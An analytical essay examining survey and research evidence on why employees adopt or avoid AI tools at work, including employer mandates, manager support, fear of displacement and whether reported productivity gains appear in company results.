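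The link between AI use and fear of losing a job also varies with how employees feel they are treated at work. Makridis found that employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their organization cared about their wellbeing, were about six to seven points less likely to expect to lose their job to AI. The difference was concentrated among frequent users. The link between frequent use and fear was 6.8 points smaller for workers who gave the highest rating for respect than for those who gave a lower one. For care about wellbeing, it was 11.1 points smaller, although the abstract of the underlying working paper, *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), puts the reduction at up to 9.0 points.

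In the working paper's most detailed model of respect, frequent AI users are 6 points more likely to fear displacement. If the 6.8-point reduction comes from the same model, the link disappears among workers who feel most respected.

Gallup's article exaggerates what this could do for the workforce as a whole. It compares the 6.8 points with the roughly 19% of workers who feared losing their job in early 2026 and calls the reduction "a large share of the total." But the 6.8 points apply to frequent users, who were 28% of employees. Even if all of them moved from a lower rating for respect to the highest, weakening the link would reduce the overall share by only about

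0.28 × 6.8 ≈ 1.9 points.

The study's main strength is that it follows the same people over time. Comparing each worker's answers with those from a year earlier removes the influence of stable traits, such as a gloomy temperament, but not of events that change several things at once. An announcement of job cuts may make employees feel less respected and more afraid of AI in the same month, even if neither feeling causes the other. The data therefore can't prove that managers reassure workers, despite the article's title.

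When workers thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower and their burnout 0.18 standard deviations higher than when the same people did not think so. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job. Employers have good reason to address displacement fear among people who already use AI heavily. Addressing it is a less promising way to persuade non-users to start, because good management made little difference to fear even among infrequent users.

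## What employers do to raise use, and whether it answers the objections

In April, Jones concluded that executives' efforts to address common employee concerns "have fallen short." In February, Jones (2026), in *Behind Microsoft’s efforts to push AI adoption*, described how some companies were encouraging use and suggested that a lack of dedicated training might explain low use. In June 2025, about 70 people from Microsoft's engineering teams stopped their normal work for a week to discuss how to work with AI, then worked more slowly for two weeks so that new habits could form. Citi requires the 180,000 employees with access to its AI tools to complete only a 30-minute module on writing prompts, and about 4,000 have volunteered as "AI champions" to encourage colleagues. Perplexity, an AI search company, pays for prizes such as $500 gift cards for its customers' employees.

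Employers' programs to raise AI use mostly offer skills, time and rewards. They may help people who feel unprepared, but only about a fifth of holdouts gave that reason in Gallup's February survey, while 43% said they were ethically opposed to using AI.

### What it would take to show that the efforts fell short

Jones's conclusion needs evidence about what employers did, whether it reached the employees who had objections, and whether those employees then changed their minds. Gallup's published results contain none of this. Holdouts said why they don't use AI, but Gallup reports no question about whether their employers had tried to address those objections.

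Surveying only holdouts is also the wrong way to judge whether a policy worked. Suppose 100 employees avoid AI because they worry about privacy, and a new policy persuades 60 of them to start using it. A later survey of holdouts would include only the 40 who still worry, so the policy would look like a failure even though it had worked for most of the original group.

A fair test would record employees' objections, follow the same people after their employer acted, and compare them with similar employees whose employers did nothing. Gallup could do much of this with its panel. Until someone runs such a test, we can't tell whether employers have answered the objections badly, answered them well for some people, or not tried to answer them.

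Kemp writes that the conditions found alongside higher AI use "offer a path to addressing these concerns." This is more hopeful than Jones's conclusion, but Gallup has tested neither.

### The four conditions Gallup measured

Gallup asked employees whose organizations provide AI tools how much they agreed with statements about their workplace. Those who strongly agreed were much more likely to use AI frequently.

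| Statement | Frequent users among those who strongly agree | Frequent users among the rest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI integrates well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
| My manager actively supports using AI | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
| My organization supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% | 28 points |
| My organization has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

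"The rest" includes people who agreed, but not strongly, so the 44% in the second row isn't the rate under hostile managers. Many employees in that row may have managers who mildly favor AI.

The first row can't describe everyone in these organizations. If it did, their overall rate of frequent use would be at least 55%. Only leaders were above that level, and individual contributors, by far the largest group, were at 46%, so the overall rate was probably around 50%. Gallup may have asked only people who use AI about integration, or excluded those who had no opinion. In either case, many holdouts are probably missing, so the comparison is better evidence about why some users use AI often than about why other people never start.

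On its web page about AI at work, Gallup calls manager support "the strongest driver of widespread adoption." In the February figures, the gap for manager support was only one point wider than the gap for integration, and neither gap shows causation.

Strong manager support for AI use is uncommon. Gallup found in May 2026 that 36% of employees in AI-adopting organizations strongly agreed that their manager supported their team's use of AI. *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports a four-point rise in manager support since the first quarter. Only 47% of employees worked in AI-adopting organizations in May, so employees who reported strong support there made up about 17% of the whole workforce.

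Clear AI plans are more common among employers that have adopted AI than the figure for all employees suggests. In August, 26% of all US employees said their organization had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI, and Gallup described the remaining three quarters as a "strategy vacuum." But only 49% said their organization had adopted AI, and an employer without AI has no plan to announce. If everyone who reported a plan worked for an organization that had adopted AI, about 53% of employees in those organizations had heard one (26 ÷ 49).

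Still, communication may be falling behind adoption. Makridis also puts the share of employees reporting a clear plan at 26% in early 2026, when 41% said their organization had adopted AI. By the same arithmetic, the share of employees in adopting organizations who had heard a plan fell from about 63% then to 53% by August. The two figures cover slightly different age groups, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop would make sense if employers that had just introduced AI had not yet explained what it was for.

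### Which objections these conditions could answer

A clear policy is the natural way to address worries about privacy and compliance. It can reassure an employee who doesn't know whether pasting a customer's details into a chatbot breaks a rule, but if it confirms that it does, the employee still won't use AI. This may be one reason policies had the smallest gap of the four conditions. Employers also seem to have been slow to write them. In 2024, 70% of employees told Gallup that their organization had no guidance or policies on AI, Den Houter reported, and little had changed a year later.

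Better integration and training could change the minds of employees who doubt that AI is useful. An employee may reconsider if the tool appears in a program they already use, or if a trainer shows it doing one of their own tasks. A general lesson on prompts seems less likely to persuade them. Kemp gives no figure for training, but Den Houter found that in 2024 nearly half of employees who used AI at least once a year said their organization had offered them no AI training. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) reports that in a November 2025 survey, a sizable share of workers considered AI training important, while a significant share of employers did not yet provide AI tools or training in how to use them.

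Manager support best addresses the most common reason for not using AI, a preference for current ways of working. Habits take time to change, and a manager can allow slower work for a few weeks, as Microsoft did, or suggest which task to start with.

None of the four conditions addresses ethical objections. An employee who objects to how AI suppliers obtained their training data could strongly agree with all four statements and still refuse to use the tools.

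### Why the correlations may mislead

Manager support and AI use are both measured from the same employee's answers. Someone who uses AI every day has more occasion to discuss it with their manager, and may notice support that a teammate who avoids AI never sees. People who like AI may also give a kinder rating to a boss who likes it. In these cases the employee's use of AI leads to the good rating, rather than the reverse.

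The type of job can also produce a gap. Take 1,000 employees and suppose that manager support has no effect at all. Half of them have jobs that suit AI, where 70% use it frequently and 60% have strongly supportive managers. The other half have jobs that don't suit it, where 30% use it frequently and 15% have such managers. The rates of frequent use would be

with strong support: (300 × 0.70 + 75 × 0.30) ÷ 375 = 62%

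without it: (200 × 0.70 + 425 × 0.30) ÷ 625 ≈ 43%.

The managers in this example changed nobody's behavior, yet the gap is 19 points, more than half of the 34 that Gallup found. The example doesn't prove that Gallup's gap arose this way. But managers of programmers probably do promote AI more than managers of cleaners, and Kemp's comparison doesn't adjust for employees' jobs.

### Makridis's study of AI strategy and use

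Makridis's paper on managers and AI adoption goes further than the comparisons on Gallup's site. It uses Gallup surveys of 33,743 workers from between 2023 and early 2026. Its main measure of management is a yes-or-no question about whether the employer has communicated a clear plan or strategy for integrating AI.

Workers who said yes were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, after adjusting for personal characteristics such as age and education, the survey date and six ratings of the workplace. Once the analysis included the strategy question, most of those ratings, including respect and concern for wellbeing, no longer predicted frequent use. Trust in leadership still did, but a worker whose trust was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely answers vary) was only 1.6 percentage points more likely to be a frequent user.

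If the 27-point gap held in early 2026, when 28% of employees were frequent users and 26% reported a strategy, about 48% of those who reported a strategy would have been frequent users, compared with 21% of those who didn't. But the group without a strategy includes people whose employers had no AI, so part of the gap may reflect whether employees had tools rather than how well anyone explained them. The main analysis also doesn't adjust for occupation or industry, because too many employees' answers on these were missing.

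Whether someone reports a "clear strategy" also depends partly on the person, not just the employer. College graduates were about 10 points more likely than others to report one, though many of them presumably work alongside people without degrees. Employees who had received meaningful feedback in the past week were also more likely to report one. Makridis infers that people learn their company's AI strategy more from everyday conversations with managers than from formal announcements. That seems plausible, though managers may also give more feedback to employees who read the announcements.

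Makridis calls this part of the analysis descriptive. The stricter comparisons, which track the same people over time, concern wellbeing rather than AI use, so neither analysis can show that announcing a strategy makes people use AI more.

#### The model

The paper explains the pattern with a model in which a worker chooses *a*, the share of tasks to do with AI, so as to maximize

*a* × B(E, S) − c(*a*; θ).

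B is the return from using AI on a task. It rises with E, the employer's investment in training and in fitting AI into existing work, and it can rise with S, the clarity of what managers say about AI. The cost to the worker, c, covers the effort of experimenting and the risk of looking foolish or careless. Each additional task costs more than the last, but trust, θ, makes every one of them cheaper. The worker keeps using AI for more tasks until the return on one more equals its cost:

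B(E, S) = c_a(*a*\*; θ),

where c_a is the marginal cost, the cost of extending AI to slightly more of the work, and *a*\* is the share the worker settles on.

Suppose, for example, that c = *a*² ÷ 2θ. The marginal cost is then *a* ÷ θ, and the worker chooses *a*\* = θ × B. If B is 0.6 and trust (θ) is 0.5, the worker uses AI for 30% of tasks. If trust rises to 0.8, the share rises to 48%, even though the tool has not improved.

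The model also assumes that investment and clarity reinforce each other. An expensive tool achieves less if nobody knows what it is for, and a memo doesn't achieve much without a usable tool.

This reasonably explains why users differ from one workplace to another. It explains holdouts less well, because it treats all workers in a firm as identical, so they would all choose the same *a*. To represent an ethical objector, we could add a personal penalty *m* for every task done with AI. The worker in the example would then choose θ × (B − *m*), or zero if *m* is at least as large as B. If *m* is that large, more trust makes no difference and the employer could only raise B, but someone who thinks using AI is wrong may not accept a higher return as compensation.

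#### Engagement and burnout

The rest of the paper is about whether frequent AI use goes with better or worse working lives. Frequent users without a clear strategy from their employer were about as engaged (Gallup's term for involved in and enthusiastic about their work) as people who rarely or never used AI. Those with one were about 0.2 standard deviations more engaged. Burnout was 0.115 standard deviations higher among frequent users without a strategy, and a strategy offset 0.074 of that.

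These results shrink when Makridis compares each worker only with the same worker at other times. The extra engagement associated with having both frequent use and a strategy falls from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations, and the effect on burnout is no longer distinguishable from zero. So most of the original difference seems to come from which people work at employers with a strategy, rather than from the strategy itself.

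A third comparison follows people who changed employers. Gallup's data don't identify employers, so Makridis infers a move when someone's reported time in their job drops by more than a year between surveys. Among these workers, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher, and a clear strategy offset 0.234 of that difference. The estimate for engagement pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rely on. Changing employers alters the work environment more sharply than a new memo does, but people choose where they go, and a better employer may offer both a clear AI strategy and lighter workloads.

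Makridis lists Gallup first among four affiliations, thanks its chief workplace scientist, Jim Harter, for input, and says the views in the paper are not those of the institutions. The finding that managers matter suits Gallup's consulting business. Makridis is nonetheless open about the weaker results and explicitly makes no claim to have identified causes.

Gallup's own article on engagement is less careful. It reports that 48% of employees whose managers actively support AI are engaged, compared with 30% of others, and that engagement is 15 points higher where employers have a clear plan. It calls AI use "more clearly the operating factor" behind an eight-point engagement gap between weekly and less frequent users in organizations with AI. Makridis's comparisons of the same people over time give good reason to doubt that AI use explains this gap.

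National engagement figures don't show whether manager support raises engagement. Even if support caused the whole 18-point gap, its four-point rise during the spring would have lifted national engagement by only about a third of a point (0.04 × 18 × 0.47), too little to notice. National engagement fell to 29% in the third quarter of 2026, down two points from the second, according to *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026). Harter (2026), in *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years*, linked the low level to less clarity about expectations and fewer employees feeling cared about.

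### Encouragement, example and training

In the largest study of employer encouragement, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where AI chatbots are relevant, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024. Use was 83% where employers encouraged it and 47% where they did not. Use also differed less between demographic groups where employers encouraged it.

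A later summary of the research, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reports that 43% of the workers were at workplaces that explicitly encouraged chatbot use, and only 6% faced a ban. Of the workplaces that encouraged use, 61% provided a company chatbot and 39% offered training. About 41% of workers used chatbots even where employers took no active steps. Looking only at occupations where chatbots are useful removes some of the problem with Gallup's comparison. But employers still chose whether to encourage use, and those with the most willing staff may have done so first.

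Telling people that AI is useful doesn't seem to be enough to get them to use it. In *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) ran an experiment within an earlier survey of 100,000 Danish workers, giving some of them expert assessments of what ChatGPT could do in their jobs. The information changed workers' beliefs and intentions but had limited effect on whether they adopted the tool. Workers often named employer restrictions and a need for training as obstacles. Employers can remove both, which may raise use more than only sending out success stories.

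People may pay more attention to what colleagues do. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used Microsoft's records to see which of its engineers tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent, between January and April 2026. They compared engineers in the same week and division, and identified which colleagues had used the tool in the previous two weeks.

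| Colleagues already using the tool | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of those under the same manager's manager | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager | +82% | +22% |

The odds of trying the tool were 54% higher for engineers when at least a quarter of the colleagues with whom they exchanged code reviews used it. Because odds differ from probabilities, a 216% increase in the odds would raise a 5% chance of trying the tool in a given week to about 14%, and an 82% increase would raise it to about 9%. Engineers counted as continuing if they used the tool on at least five of the first 14 days.

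The pattern fits the idea that use spreads by example, but Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether engineers influenced each other or were just in similar situations. Engineers under the same senior manager often work on similar products, and the tool may suit all of them at about the same time. Managers who use the tool may also tell their engineers to use it. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns the tool's maker, and they studied engineers who already had other AI tools. An accountant with an ethical objection may respond differently to enthusiastic colleagues.

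*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), a randomized trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, found little evidence of peer effects. Copilot's effects on how people worked did not differ significantly between employees with more licensed colleagues and those with fewer. However, the trial was poorly suited to detecting peer effects, because even in the group with more licensed colleagues, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average.

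Making AI use visible can also discourage it. In Almog's experiment, freelancers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see that they were using it. When Almog asked workers in the visible group whether they wanted their feedback to include information about their reliance on AI, about 30% asked to have it removed. Managers take on some of this social risk when they demonstrate their own use, but not when they monitor their staff's.

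There is less evidence on training than its popularity suggests. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Copilot. One group had to work with AI in pairs following a set procedure, and later received training that presented AI as a "thought partner." The other group used AI however they liked in the paired task, then received ordinary training in Copilot's features. According to Microsoft's summary, the set procedure was associated with far fewer documents and lower quality, while the thought-partner training was associated with higher quality among the best individual documents. The experiment measured how well people used AI during one day, not whether training leads non-users to start using it.

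A trial at the Spanish bank BBVA should come much closer to answering that question. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro 2026), written before the trial began, describes a plan to assign about 10,000 employees at random to four equal groups. One would receive short AI training sessions, another emails with incentives and examples of use, a third both, and the last neither. The researchers planned to pay special attention to employees who had access to AI but had not made it part of their work, a group similar to Gallup's holdouts. The trial was due to end on October 31, 2026. Its main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools, so a rise would show that training or emails increased activity, but not by itself that the activity was useful.

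Another registered trial, *Making Workers AI Ready*, is due to run until May 2027 and will test whether simple information and transparent rules on AI use raise adoption. Its results could help test Kemp's suggestion that clear expectations can answer employees' concerns, though neither trial appears to target ethical objections.

### Mandates

When encouragement fails, an employer can make AI use compulsory. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a large Chinese medical-device company that tried this, with access to the text of every query its employees sent. The company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff on March 1, 2025. By the end of the month, only 14.8% had used it. The chief executive's office then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month. Employees who fell short were warned the first time and fined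 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they did so repeatedly.

By the end of June, 59.1% had tried the assistant. There was no comparison group, and some would probably have tried a new tool without the order, but a jump of 31 points in April alone is hard to explain without it. Even so, after three months of the mandate, about four in ten employees had never sent a query.

Many of those who complied made only a token effort. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12% sent exactly 200 queries and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last working days of the month. The researchers classified 31% of queries as exact repeats or unrelated to work. The true share of token queries could be higher, because a pointless question about a company product would count as work, or lower, because some people may have repeated a query to get a better answer.

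In July, after complaints that 200 queries took too much time, headquarters lowered the target to 100. Branches interpreted the memo announcing the change differently. Nineteen switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until December, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month.

| Monthly outcome | Effect of lowering the target |
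|---|---|
| All queries per employee | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (not statistically significant) |
| Sales per salesperson | About +7% |

Nine tenths of the lost queries were therefore ones the company had little reason to want. Queries scored most relevant to work rose by 11.5 per employee. Salespeople may have sold more because they spent less time filling a quota, but the data can't confirm that. The sales estimate comes from only eight branches, and its margin of error runs from roughly 1% to 13%. Branches that switched early had followed similar trends to the others beforehand, so it is less likely that they were simply doing better.

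The study compares a high quota with a lower one, so it can't show whether the company would have done better with no quota. The mandate also didn't address anyone's objections. An employee who worried about customers' privacy or thought AI was useless still had to send the queries or risk a fine.

Mandates could also make surveys harder to interpret. An employee who sends a few pointless queries every week to meet a target could truthfully tell Gallup that they use AI a few times a week, and Gallup would count them as a frequent user.

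### AI use in performance reviews

Gong and colleagues note that firms increasingly track AI use and include it in performance evaluations. If a promotion depends on how much employees use AI, they have a reason to raise their recorded use whether or not AI improves their work, as they would under a quota. A leaderboard like Uber's adds competition to that incentive.

Gallup advises companies to "build AI into performance conversations," with managers asking where AI helps, where it causes confusion and what support an employee needs. These questions could give a holdout a chance to explain an objection that nobody has asked about. But in the same article, Gallup says employees need to know how managers will evaluate their AI use, and the conversations can easily turn into the kind of usage scoring that Harter opposes.

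The Chinese employees sent extra queries when a low usage count could cost them money. Almog's freelancers gave up some accuracy to appear less reliant on AI. In both cases, people changed what the employer could see at the expense of their work. Employers that want to improve the work would do better to measure its quality and speed where they can, and let employees decide how much AI to use.

### Letting people decline

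The case for letting employees refuse AI is strongest for those who object on ethical grounds. More training won't change their reason, and a mandate would make them choose between their principles and their pay. A mandate may also harden resistance. Jones's February article mentioned a Vox report on employees fighting AI at work, whose author advised opponents to unionize.

Letting employees decline AI would also spare those for whom it is of little use. The employer would waste little money on software if it pays by the token or can give the license to someone else. The larger drawback is that employees who decline may never discover something that would help them. The Chinese mandate did get many employees to try the assistant, and a person who has never tried AI on their own work has a weaker basis for calling it useless.

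As a compromise, an employer could require employees to try AI briefly on their own tasks, excluding confidential material, and then let them choose whether to keep using it. This would address untested doubts about usefulness without rewarding queries that serve no purpose. Employees with ethical objections might refuse even the trial, and an employer could reasonably excuse them unless their job depends on AI. If a team has rebuilt its process around an AI tool, one person's refusal may create work for everyone else, which would give the employer a better reason to insist than an adoption target does.

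## Whether use turns into productivity and changed work

An employer that sets a target for AI use assumes that more use will lead to better or cheaper work. Kemp reports that in Gallup's February survey, 65% of employees in organizations that had adopted AI said it had improved their productivity and efficiency, including 16% who called the effect extremely positive. Fewer than one in ten said the effect was negative. But only about one in ten strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done in their organization.

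In May, Gallup found that 65% of employees in AI-adopting organizations again reported a positive effect on productivity, including 17% who called it extremely positive, and 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed work. By then, 47% of employees worked in such organizations, up from 41%. As a share of all US employees, those reporting a productivity gain therefore rose from about 27% to 31%, and those who strongly agreed that AI had transformed work rose from about 4% to nearly 7%.

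In February, 49 of the 65 percentage points of positive answers came from people who called the effect only somewhat positive. Someone who saves ten minutes a week on email could give that answer.

### The 21% and the 31%

Press reports gave different figures for how many employees think AI has transformed work. Semafor's Rachyl Jones wrote that "of the employees who are using AI," 65% reported positive outcomes and only 21% called it transformational. But Gallup's 65% is a share of all employees in AI-adopting organizations, including some who never use AI, and it leaves out people who use AI at organizations that have not adopted it.

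Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that 21% said AI was transforming how work gets done. DeepLearning.AI's *AI at Work, Quantified* reports that 31% of employees in organizations that used AI said it had changed how they worked.

The figures are consistent if 21% chose "agree" and about 10% chose "strongly agree," for a total of 31%. This is an inference, since Kemp's text gives only the "strongly agree" share. The 21% could also be a mix-up, because 21% of leaders who use AI call its effect on their productivity extremely positive. But two outlets linked the 21% to transformation, so the first explanation is more likely. If it is right, Semafor left out those who chose "strongly agree" and understated total agreement by about a third.

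*Global worker engagement at five-year low, Gallup finds*, a Benefits and Pensions Monitor article on Gallup's annual global report, gives a fourth figure, 12%. This is also the share of respondents who strongly agreed, and it probably comes from a different round of the survey.

Much of the published gap between productivity and transformation comes from comparing a loose threshold with a strict one. Gallup compares the 65% of employees who report any positive effect on their own productivity with the small share who *strongly* agree that their organization has changed. If we count any level of agreement that the organization has changed, the February figures are 65% and 31%. If we count only the strongest answers to both questions, they are 16% and about 10%. Employees are still more likely to report a gain than a transformation under either threshold.

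### Reported gains by number and type of uses

Employees who use AI for more purposes are much more likely to say it improves their productivity. In the May survey, Kemp found that 45% of those using AI for one or two purposes reported a positive effect, compared with 66% for three or four, 78% for five or six, and 90% for seven or more.

Kemp cautions that this doesn't prove that adding uses would increase the benefit. People who find AI valuable may look for more ways to use it, and some jobs offer more opportunities than others. Even so, only 45% of people who use AI for one or two purposes report a gain, so employers that raise the number of users by persuading holdouts to use it for an occasional email may see little benefit.

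The type of use seems to matter less than the number of uses. About 77% of people who used AI for coding or automation reported a positive effect, as did 76% of those who used it for presentations and 75% of those who used it for data analysis, compared with 68% for writing and 65% for research. Part of this difference may come from the number of uses, because someone who codes with AI probably also uses it to search and write, and people with many uses report more gains whatever those uses are.

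Leaders report the strongest effects on their productivity. Among AI users, 21% of leaders called the effect extremely positive, compared with 13% of individual contributors. This may be because leaders use AI more often. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of leaders and 26% of individual contributors used it frequently in the spring. Kemp also found high reported gains among healthcare workers who use AI and among technical and professional staff. Service workers and office support staff were more likely to report little or no effect, or a negative one.

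### How much time AI saves

In November 2026, Kemp reported that frequent users spent less time searching and writing than before they started using AI at work, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort.

The survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming provides an estimate of the total time saved. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reports that in May, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work and that it saved time equal to 2.2% of all work hours. That is about 53 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. If users account for all of the savings and work typical hours, each of them saves

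2.2% ÷ 0.452 ≈ 4.9% of working time, or about two hours a week.

Since people spent 6.3% of work hours using generative AI, each hour with it saved about 21 minutes.

The savings are very unevenly distributed. In the Northeastern University survey from the summer of 2026, Lazer and colleagues found that 33% of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9% who reported saving at least eight hours accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Even if everyone in these groups saved only the minimum, the average across all workers would be

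(0.24 × 1) + (0.09 × 8) = 0.96 hours a week.

This lower bound is close to the economists' 53 minutes. Both estimates suggest that AI saves the average American worker about an hour a week, while most workers save little or nothing.

Workers who save time produce more only if they use that time for other useful work. If an analyst writes a report in three hours instead of four, the analyst's productivity on that task rises by a third, but the employer gets no extra work if the analyst uses the spare hour to take a longer lunch or work at a less stressful pace. That benefit has some value to the analyst but will not appear in the company's accounts.

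*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) tested whether workers who saved more time also produced more. The correlation was 0.008, practically zero, and adjusting for demographics, occupation and industry did not reveal a relationship. The paper suggests that workers are still at an early stage and that output gains are likely to follow. Workers estimated both their time savings and their output themselves, and errors in such estimates make a real relationship harder to detect, though a strong one should still have been visible.

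### Why self-reported gains can mislead

People may be wrong about whether AI saves them time. The best-known example is a randomized trial by METR, which evaluates AI models. According to Dubach, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they used AI, although they thought it had made them 20% faster.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, so it is a poor guide to how today's tools affect developers. METR began a new experiment that August, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) called the new data unreliable and said these refusals probably made AI's benefit look too small. METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, according to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. The original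 trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

METR later surveyed technical workers, who reported that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) gave tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were so large. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual gains.

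*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), however, describes a study in which developers underestimated how much GitHub's Copilot had increased their productivity. Gallup's 65% could therefore be too low as well as too high. It measures how many people think AI helps them, not how much more they produce.

Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap among finance executives. They asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker, then calculated a second figure from the same executives' estimates of how AI had affected revenue and employment:

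implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

| Average effect of AI on labor productivity | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

For 2025, the directly reported gain was three times the implied one. At least three quarters of firms had no implied gain at all.

The paper calls the second figure "measured," but it also comes from executives' opinions about what AI did. It can show whether their answers are consistent with each other, but nobody checked those answers against company accounts. The survey also offered answers in ranges, such as 1% to 5%, and counted "little to no change" as zero, so a half-percent gain would probably not appear in either figure.

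Baslandze and colleagues think the gap reflects improvements that have not yet produced revenue. A team may finish a product sooner in 2025 but not sell it until 2026. Real gains may also not show up in revenue if a company lowers its prices or improves a service without charging more. But executives who approved the spending may have exaggerated its results.

### What companies report

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the share seeing no effect on productivity at 89% and the average productivity gain at 0.29%.

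Another version of the abstract by Yotzov and colleagues says "over 80%," which explains why press reports of the same survey differ. Tom's Hardware, for instance, wrote that over 80% of companies using AI saw no productivity gains. The paper's figures appear to cover all firms, including the 31% that don't use AI and presumably saw no effect from it. Without them, the share of AI-using firms that saw no effect would be

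(89 − 31) ÷ 69 ≈ 84%.

So Tom's Hardware's version is probably about right, even though it describes a different group from the one in the abstract.

In the consultancy McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 37% of respondents said AI accounted for at least some of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although the share of AI-using organizations expanding AI across the company had risen from 38% to 44%. Among respondents who used AI, 80% said it had improved their own productivity.

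McKinsey's 80% is not comparable with Gallup's 65%, because 72% of the McKinsey respondents who described their own use were executives or senior managers and only 13% were individual contributors. The 37% doesn't show whether companies that already benefited are now benefiting more, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years.

Even respondents who saw no effect on overall profit reported savings in particular departments. About four in ten respondents whose organizations used AI in supply chain management said it had reduced costs there. Such savings may be too small to notice in company-wide profit, or other expenses, including the cost of AI itself, may cancel them out.

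### Why individual gains and company results differ

Employees' and executives' answers contradict each other less than they seem to. Suppose 65% of a company's employees each save one hour in a 40-hour week. All of them can truthfully say that AI has made them more productive, but the company has saved only

0.65 × (1 ÷ 40) ≈ 1.6% of its working time.

If half of that time goes into extra output, output rises by about 0.8%. An executive could easily miss a change that small, or attribute it to a new product or a good year for sales.

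Light use seems to be the best-supported explanation for the small total. American workers in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, and the executives for about 1.5, which is too little time for even a very good tool to change a company much.

Low adoption also limits the gains, but they would still be modest if everyone used AI. If every non-user saved as much time as current users do, generative AI would save 4.9% of work hours instead of 2.2%. The increase would almost certainly be smaller, because many non-users have jobs that suit AI less well. It would also take many light users to save as much time as one person who saves eight hours a week.

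Whether such gains repay the spending depends on the company's AI budget. Barrero and colleagues found that companies planned to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026. If each employee costs $90,000 per year, a company would need benefits worth about 2.3% of its labor costs to recover that amount. The median large firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues expected to spend $258 per employee, which it could recover with benefits of about 0.3% at the same labor cost. Many companies might therefore break even on a gain too small for their executives to notice. Generative AI saves the average worker 2.2% of work hours. Even if a company with average spending put all that time to good use, it would fall slightly short and would also need AI to bring in revenue or cut other costs.

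Kemp says the gap exists because many organizations have not redesigned their workflows, roles or processes around AI. This is plausible, because if an engineer writes code in half the time but still waits a week for approval, the customer gets it only slightly sooner. McKinsey's results offer limited support for this explanation. The roughly 6% of respondents it calls high performers fundamentally redesign workflows more than others do, but McKinsey defines high performers partly as those attributing at least 5% of profit to AI, so it selected them for their success. Other companies may have redesigned their work without benefiting. McKinsey also has a commercial interest in this explanation because it advises companies on such changes.

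Economists have seen delayed returns from new technology before. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth accelerated in the 1990s, and Baslandze and colleagues cite research suggesting that the gains came in industries that reorganized production around the new technology. They also found that the gains executives reported for 2025 roughly matched the revenue-based gains they expected for 2026, which is consistent with revenue lagging by about a year.

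That match depends on a forecast, though, and executives may be too optimistic about AI. Executives in the four-country survey expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, almost five times the gain they reported for the previous three. American executives expected 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9%. Baslandze and colleagues show that finance chiefs usually forecast their own firms' sales well, which is a reason to take their AI forecasts seriously. But predicting next year's sales is easier than predicting the effect of a new technology, and McKinsey's respondents have already overestimated how quickly AI would reduce jobs.

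Some of the gains may not exist. The strongest evidence for this is the near-zero correlation between time saved and output, at least if we judge gains by what employers receive. The evidence doesn't show that AI has no effect, since executives report positive changes on average and AI tools have improved since the four-country survey. But companies can't assume that returns will come with time.

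### Disruption and staffing

Employees in AI-adopting organizations reported more upheaval over the past year than other employees did. In the February survey, Gallup asked about disruptive workplace change and whether the organization was hiring and expanding or letting people go and shrinking.

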